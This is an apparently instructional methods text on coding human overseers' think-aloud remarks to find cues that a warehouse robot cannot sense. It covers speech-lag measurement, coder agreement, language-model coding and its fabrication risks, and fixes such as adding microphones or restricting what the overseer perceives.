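Timing does little to show which of two closely spaced cues prompted a remark. If the cues came 1.9 and 1.6 seconds before the remark, their probabilities would be about 54 and 46 percent. Even when one cue fits the average lag exactly, the other must be about a second away for timing alone to make the first nine times as likely.

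An engineer should record both probabilities, 54 and 46 percent, instead of only the likelier cue. "Something's coming" fits a horn, a pedestrian or a forklift, but a more specific remark might identify the cue.

Without a list of possible cues, the engineer can subtract the average lag and search around the resulting time. Allowing two standard deviations on either side gives a window from 40.2 to 42.2 seconds. To explain the stop, the engineer ends the window at 41.8 seconds, which leaves 16 steps to examine. This window is much less precise than the word timestamps might suggest, but it includes the horn.

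### Measuring the lag with planted events

A team can measure speech lag by staging events at known times, such as playing a horn through a speaker behind the shelving or having a colleague roll an empty cart into view. A microphone near the speaker should record when the sound comes out, since a wireless speaker may play it late.

Each planted event should be at least ten seconds away from anything else the overseer might mention. A listener can then match the remark to the event by its content, without assuming anything about the lag the team is trying to measure. The team should tell overseers beforehand that some events will be planted, but not which ones or when. It should also mark these events in the log so that it can leave them out of the robot's training.

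With 25 lags averaging 1.9 seconds, the 95 percent interval for the mean extends about 0.2 seconds either way. The standard deviation is harder to estimate. If the measured value is 0.5 seconds, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.7, which would put the horn's probability between 98 and 77 percent. With 100 lags, the probability range narrows to 96 to 86 percent.

Planting five events in each 40-minute session would produce 25 events over five sessions. Planting many more per session would save time, but overseers who see hazards constantly may become more willing to act and speak. Song and Wolfe's drivers similarly judged scenes differently when hazards were common.

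The planted events should resemble the real ones. Only some should require the overseer to press the stop button, because pressing it may delay the remark. The events should include both sounds and sights, and a few should occur while the overseer is already talking. If the lags differ clearly between these cases, the engineer needs a separate mean and standard deviation for each.

Overseers won't mention every planted event, and the team should count the omissions. The share of planted horns leading to a stop that the overseer mentioned estimates $c$, the probability of mentioning a cue that contributed to a stop. The team can use this estimate to judge how much an overseer's silence about a horn means.

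The recordings of planted events should go through the same microphone, file format and software as the rest. If WhisperX then timestamps every word 60 milliseconds late, the measured lag will be 60 milliseconds too long, and the two errors will cancel when the engineer works backward from a remark. After changing any equipment or software, the team should plant a few more events to check whether the lag has changed.

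As a final test, the engineer takes remarks from ordinary sessions in which the overseer names the cue, such as "horn," hides the words, and calculates each possible cue's probability from timing alone. Of the cues given a probability of about 90 percent, roughly nine in ten should be the one the overseer named. If only six in ten are, the lag probably varies more during real work than it did with the planted events, and the engineer should use a wider lag distribution.

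## Coding the reasons and testing for hidden cues

After an engineer has matched an overseer's remarks to the robot's steps, counting the hidden cues still takes judgment, because people can disagree about what a remark like "something's coming" refers to. The count also depends on overseers being right about what made them intervene. A team can check this by removing a cue and seeing whether overseers still intervene.

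### Turning remarks into data

Coding means sorting pieces of speech into a fixed set of categories. Each piece should hold one thought, so "coming up to the crossing, fine, there's a horn, forklift" becomes four units. For each unit, a coder writes down the cue the overseer named, then records whether it was present in the agent's observations, absent from them, or unclear. The warehouse robot has a forward camera and no microphone, so its codes might look like this:

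| Remark | Cue named | In the agent's observations? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pallet on the left." | Pallet | Present |
| "There's a horn." | Horn | Absent |
| "Something's coming." | Pedestrian or horn | Unclear |
| "It did this last time." | The robot's earlier behavior | Absent, unless the robot's memory goes back that far |
| "It's forgotten the wall." | None, only a belief about the robot | Unclear |
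| "Don't like that." | None | No usable reason |

"Absent" needs a precise meaning, and research on programs that learn from better-informed programs supplies one. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, show that a student program can copy its teacher exactly if

$$a^T \perp o^T \mid o^S$$

In words, once you know the student's observation $o^S$, also knowing the teacher's observation $o^T$ doesn't help you predict the teacher's action $a^T$. The coder therefore judges whether someone with only the agent's observations could have known the information behind the teacher's action. If the camera already showed the forklift clearly when the horn sounded, the horn added little, and the coder should mark the information as present.

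Coders should judge this from the images the agent received, at the size it received them. The robots in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* used images of 96 by 72 pixels. A distant forklift that is obvious on full-size video might cover only a few pixels at that size.

Coders also shouldn't know whether the overseer then stopped the robot, or whether anything went wrong. Someone who knows that a stop followed will tend to read "horn" as the reason for it. Remarks like "stopping it" and video of the robot halting both reveal the outcome. To hide it, one person can name the cues from short audio clips in random order, with those remarks cut out and clips from uneventful periods mixed in. A second person can then compare each cue with the agent's observations, using recordings that end before any stop.

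Overseers also talk about the agent itself. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert and colleagues had nine people think aloud while watching videos of a program learning to cross a frozen lake without falling through the holes. The researchers split the speech into 264 statements, grouped those with similar meanings, and repeated the grouping three times. They found four themes: the agent's goals (23 statements), its knowledge (36), how it made decisions (50) and how it learned (18). One person said the agent "seems not to realize what the idea is." The themes covered just under half of the statements.

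In a larger study, 34 people wrote answers about a simulated cleaning robot and a robot arm pushing a box of medicine. Their answers contained 1,105 statements, which Hilpert and colleagues sorted into narrower categories within the same four themes. But the researchers' questionnaire had direct questions about goals, knowledge, decisions and learning, so the study can't show that people would raise these themes unprompted. The researchers also didn't measure agreement between coders, which they recommend for future studies.

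These themes belong in a codebook for supervision because an overseer may stop the agent based on a belief about it. An overseer who says "it's forgotten the wall" may be remembering a crash from an hour ago that the current camera image doesn't show. The belief may also be wrong. Some observers thought the program wanted to cross as safely as possible, although its reward didn't include safety. A coder should record the belief even if it is wrong, and mark the cue as unclear unless the overseer says what the belief was based on.

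Without a category for "no usable reason," coders will force vague remarks into the other categories. Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026), in *Why This and Not That?*, paused a chatbot that helps people think through big decisions whenever the conversation became one-sided, and asked users why they thought that was. In 16 of 232 cases, users couldn't say. The software classed one group of 19 cases as alike, yet the users' answers fell into eight of the nine categories. The researchers caution that users may have constructed their reasons afterwards. Overseers who are only thinking aloud, and are not asked for reasons, will probably leave many more interventions unexplained.

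### Measuring agreement between coders

Suppose two people code the same 100 units as hidden (absent from the agent's observations) or not hidden (everything else). They agree on 85.

| | Coder B: hidden | Coder B: not hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: hidden | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Coder A: not hidden | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Agreement of 85 percent sounds good, but most of it could come from chance. If both coders assigned labels at random at these rates, they would agree on "hidden" for 0.20 × 0.25 of the units and on "not hidden" for 0.80 × 0.75, or 65 percent altogether. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

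$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} \approx 0.57$$

With 100 units, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.77. The table shows that at least one coder called 30 units hidden, but both coders did so for only 15. The hidden share is therefore 15 percent if both coders must call a unit hidden, and 30 percent if one is enough.

The coders should discuss the 15 disagreements, rewrite the rules and then code a fresh set of units, because recalculating kappa on the old ones would overstate their agreement. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which examines how chatbots behave when users push them, reports that agreement among three people rose from 0.46 to 0.79 on a similar scale after one person had ruled on the disputed labels. The paper acknowledges that the higher figure largely measures how consistent that person's rulings were.

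### Coding with a language model

Think-aloud studies have usually been small, partly because coding by hand is slow. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while trying to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. Whisper transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the operations the player had tried. Another program checked the graphs for errors, such as wrong sums, and sent faulty ones back for correction up to five times. The researchers discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings for containing nothing relevant to the puzzle, even though software had told people to talk when they went quiet.

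To measure the language models' accuracy, two of the researchers coded 50 recordings by hand. All seven models they tested agreed with the humans less than the humans agreed with each other, although the results for the best three overlapped considerably with the human ones. The hand coding took 8 hours and 15 minutes on average. At that pace, coding all 4,947 usable recordings would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them all in under two hours for $74.

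The study also included 60 people who were not asked to think aloud. They solved 53 percent of the problems, compared with 49 percent for those thinking aloud, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. They were also about 7 seconds faster per problem, which is consistent with earlier studies in which thinking aloud slowed people down.

Much stronger models are now available, but arithmetic is unusually easy to check. Software can catch a model that writes 8 × 2 = 14, but it can't tell when a model has written "horn" for an overseer who only said "hm." Tone is also likely to remain a problem. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) cites a comparison by Hill and colleagues in which language models did no worse than human analysts at applying fixed categories to discussions of healthcare. The models' results varied more when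 they had to interpret tone and context, and a remark like "hm, no" offers little else to interpret.

Even fairly accurate labels can lead to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 social science labeling tasks with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the most capable models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, most often by missing a real effect. Using 100 human labels protected against false discoveries better than adding many more model labels.

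A team with 200 interventions can code them by hand. One person working at the pace of Wurgaft and colleagues, who drew graphs, would need about 33 hours, and naming a cue should be quicker. A language model is more useful for coding the thousands of other remarks, which the team must do to learn how often overseers mention horns without stopping the robot.

### Whether speech adds anything to behavior

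This work is worthwhile only if speech contains information that the log doesn't. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, tested this with 72 people who reasoned aloud before each of 19 choices between gambles. A language model wrote small programs to predict each person's choices from either their other choices alone or those choices and the transcripts.

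The programs written with transcripts fit ten choices left out of the language model's instructions better for 59.7 percent of people, and the average improvement was statistically reliable. The transcripts also led to a different kind of program for 69.4 percent of people. A common change was from comparing the two gambles directly to first working out a single value for each.

The researchers also used those ten test choices to select the best program for each person, so the scores are probably too high. The comparison is still fair, because they did this both with and without transcripts. They don't report how often the kind of program changed between repeated runs without transcripts, so some of the 69.4 percent may be chance variation.

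The result is still encouraging for supervision, where behavioral data is also scarce. An overseer who intervenes three times in a session gives a program little to learn from. A robotics team could run a similar test by predicting when overseers will stop the robot in new sessions, first using only the logs from earlier sessions and then adding the coded speech from those earlier sessions. The team would have to exclude speech from the new sessions, since a remark like "stopping it" would reveal the answer.

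### When the model supplies the reason

Language models are good at completing a story, so they may supply a reason the speaker never gave. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, gave GPT-4.1 remarks from ten students solving chemistry problems and asked it to produce the next one. Its remarks were longer and more coherent than the students'. When one student said only "Two atoms," the model produced a step-by-step solution to the whole problem. Giving it more context roughly doubled the gap in coherence.

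That test involved imitating speech, but the same tendency could affect coding. Given the video, the log and an overseer's "hm, no," a model may well code the overseer as having noticed the forklift. That would be a sensible guess about the scene, but it would go into the data as something the overseer had said.

Requiring exact quotations prevents part of the problem. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, asked Microsoft Copilot in September 2024 to find themes in five published sets of health research data and support them with quotes. On average, 58 percent of Copilot's quotes were fabricated. By the same check, 15 percent of the quotes in the original researchers' own articles were also fabricated. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, blames the request, which asked for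 the whole analysis at once, and recommends giving the model less text at a time, splitting the analysis into separate steps, and adjusting the instructions after checking the results.

A short script can check every quote against the transcript, as was done in *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026). But the paper also reports that the model's summaries overlooked context and overgeneralized, even when the model had picked the same quotes as a researcher. For example, "horn" may be a genuine quote while "stopped because of the horn" is the model's addition.

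The team should give the model only the transcript when using it to label cues, and should include "no reason given" as an option. The team can also test the model by deleting the cue from 50 remarks, so that "fine, horn, stopping" becomes "fine, stopping." If the model still labels the shortened remark "horn," that label is a guess.

### How many interventions involve a hidden cue

Suppose a team has coded 200 interventions. In 30, the overseer named a hidden cue. In 120, they named only things the agent could observe, and in the other 50 they gave no usable reason. If the stated reasons are true, the hidden share is lowest when none of the 50 involved a hidden cue and highest when all of them did:

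$$\frac{30}{200} = 15\% \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{30 + 50}{200} = 40\%$$

Dropping the 50 and reporting 30 out of 150, or 20 percent, assumes that the unexplained interventions are like the explained ones. They may not be, because people say least when they are busy or acting on long practice, and hidden cues may be more or less common at those times. Having a language model guess the 50 missing reasons would also produce a single figure, but it would add no information.

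Collecting more interventions wouldn't narrow the range much, because its width is the share of interventions without a usable reason. Treating the 200 as a random sample of the overseers' work widens the range to about 11 to 47 percent.

The range also depends on the stated reasons being true. If one in ten is wrong in each group, 3 of the 30 interventions coded as responses to hidden cues were not, and 12 of the 120 others were. The range then rises to 19.5 to 44.5 percent, because people name observable cues more often and the same error rate produces more errors in the larger group.

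A wide range can still be enough for a practical decision. Suppose a team would fit a microphone if hidden cues mattered in at least 10 percent of interventions. A range of 15 to 40 percent is enough to justify the microphone, as long as the team has confirmed that the horn makes people stop the robot.

### Testing a cue by removing it

To find out, the team can stage 80 episodes in which a forklift approaches the crossing from behind the shelving. The overseer hears the horn in 40 of them, chosen at random. This is safest in a simulator, or with a dummy forklift and an overseer who listens through headphones. The team should mute only the horn, because cutting all the sound would also remove the motor noise and make the change obvious. The overseer should work in silence, so that the result applies to ordinary supervision.

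Suppose the overseer stops the robot in 24 of the 40 episodes with the horn (60 percent) and 9 of the 40 without it (22.5 percent). The difference is 37.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of

$$0.375 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{40} + \frac{0.225 \times 0.775}{40}}$$

or about 18 to 57 points.

This comparison shows that hearing the horn makes the overseer more likely to stop the robot, which speech alone can't establish. The horn sounded in randomly chosen episodes, so on average the episodes with and without it didn't differ in any other way. The conclusion doesn't depend on the overseer's memory or self-knowledge.

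If hearing a horn never prevents an overseer from stopping, then about 15 of the 24 stops wouldn't have happened without it (37.5 divided by 60 is 62.5 percent, with an interval of roughly 30 to 80 percent), though the team can't tell which 15 from this experiment. The nine stops without a horn suggest that the overseer also used another cue, perhaps the reflection of the forklift's beacon, which the team could test next.

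Some episodes should have a horn but no forklift. If the overseer stops the robot in those too, the horn alone is enough to prompt a stop. Others should have neither, so that the overseer doesn't come to expect a forklift every time.

Even a well-run test can mislead if forklifts normally sound their horns at the crossing, because silence may reassure the overseer. The test then partly measures the effect of false reassurance. If removing the horn makes no difference, the overseer may still be relying on it, because an overseer who can also see the beacon may stop the robot on either cue. The team would have to remove both to check. Small effects need far more episodes. An 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 60 to 50 percent requires about 385 episodes in each condition.

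Some cues, such as an overseer's memory of yesterday's crash, can't be removed, but a team could compare overseers who saw the crash with others who didn't.

### Adding a sensor

The obvious response to a confirmed cue is to let the agent detect it. In *MicCheck* (2025), adding a cheap clip-on microphone to a robot raised its success at picking up and pouring from 4 of 10 attempts to 8 of 10. With so few attempts, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the microphone had no effect. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025) reports a similar pattern with touch. Robots that lacked any of the force signals the human demonstrator had reacted to ran out of time significantly more often. Because they couldn't sense the real cause, they were more likely to react to something in the image that had only coincided with it.

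The agent also needs the information in a usable form. In one task in *S2A2* (2026), a robot had to find the object making a sound. It sometimes did worse when it received the sound's frequencies without its direction than when it received no sound at all. A warehouse robot that hears a horn but can't tell its direction, for example, might stop for forklifts three aisles away.

A team should also check that the robot uses its new sensor. *Listen Before Act* (2026) describes training a robot on demonstrations in which its view is the same but the sound differs, so only the sound can explain the difference in actions. The researchers then swapped the sounds to see whether the robot's actions changed, which applies the horn experiment to the robot instead of the overseer.

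A microphone won't help with the beacon or with any cue the overseers never mentioned. The old interventions also have no audio, unless another microphone was recording the room, so the team may have to collect many of them again.

### Marking or excluding interventions

If adding a sensor is impractical, the team can leave the affected interventions out of training, but removing only those can bias the remaining data. Suppose forklifts come through the crossing on one pass in twenty. If the team deletes only the passes on which the overseer stopped the robot, the data will show a crossing where nobody ever needs to stop. It is safer to exclude every pass through the crossing, or to mark them all so that the training software doesn't learn from them whether to stop.

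Either way, the robot still hasn't learned what to do there, so someone has to write a rule, such as slowing down at every crossing. Also, the team can exclude only the interventions it knows about. Removing the 30 where the operator named a hidden cue leaves up to 50 more in the data. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) points out that discarding data increases the collection time for each example kept. Dropping 30 interventions out of 200 raises it by about 18 percent.

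### Changing what the overseer can perceive

The remaining option is to give the overseer only what the agent receives. This helped the robots in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, and more data may be a poor substitute. When the operator watched directly, tripling the data brought only limited gains for policies trained among moving robots.

But limiting the view doesn't remove what people already know. In the out-of-view block experiment in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, a robot trained by an operator who could see the block directly chose the correct arm 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing. When the operator saw only what the robot saw but already knew where the block was, the robot chose correctly 53 percent of the time. This rose to 100 percent only when the operator first had the robot lean over and look, an improvement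 of 47 points (interval 27 to 64). Even then, the robot completed the task only 60 percent of the time, so the hidden information was not the only cause of failure. Like the operator who already knew where the block was, an overseer who wears headphones may still know that the forklifts start at nine.

Limiting what the overseer sees can also produce more useful behavior. In one task used by Mammadov and colleagues, the student program sees only the three squares in front of it. An unrestricted teacher sees all the neighboring squares, so it never needs to turn around. A teacher restricted to what the student can know has to turn and look, and the student can copy that behavior. Similarly, an overseer who sees only the camera feed might stop the robot at the crossing and have it look both ways.

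To keep the session safe, someone whose sight and hearing are not restricted needs a separate stop button. If a forklift is still hidden from the camera after the robot has stopped to look, neither the robot nor the restricted overseer will know it is there. The team has to keep stops from that button out of the training data.
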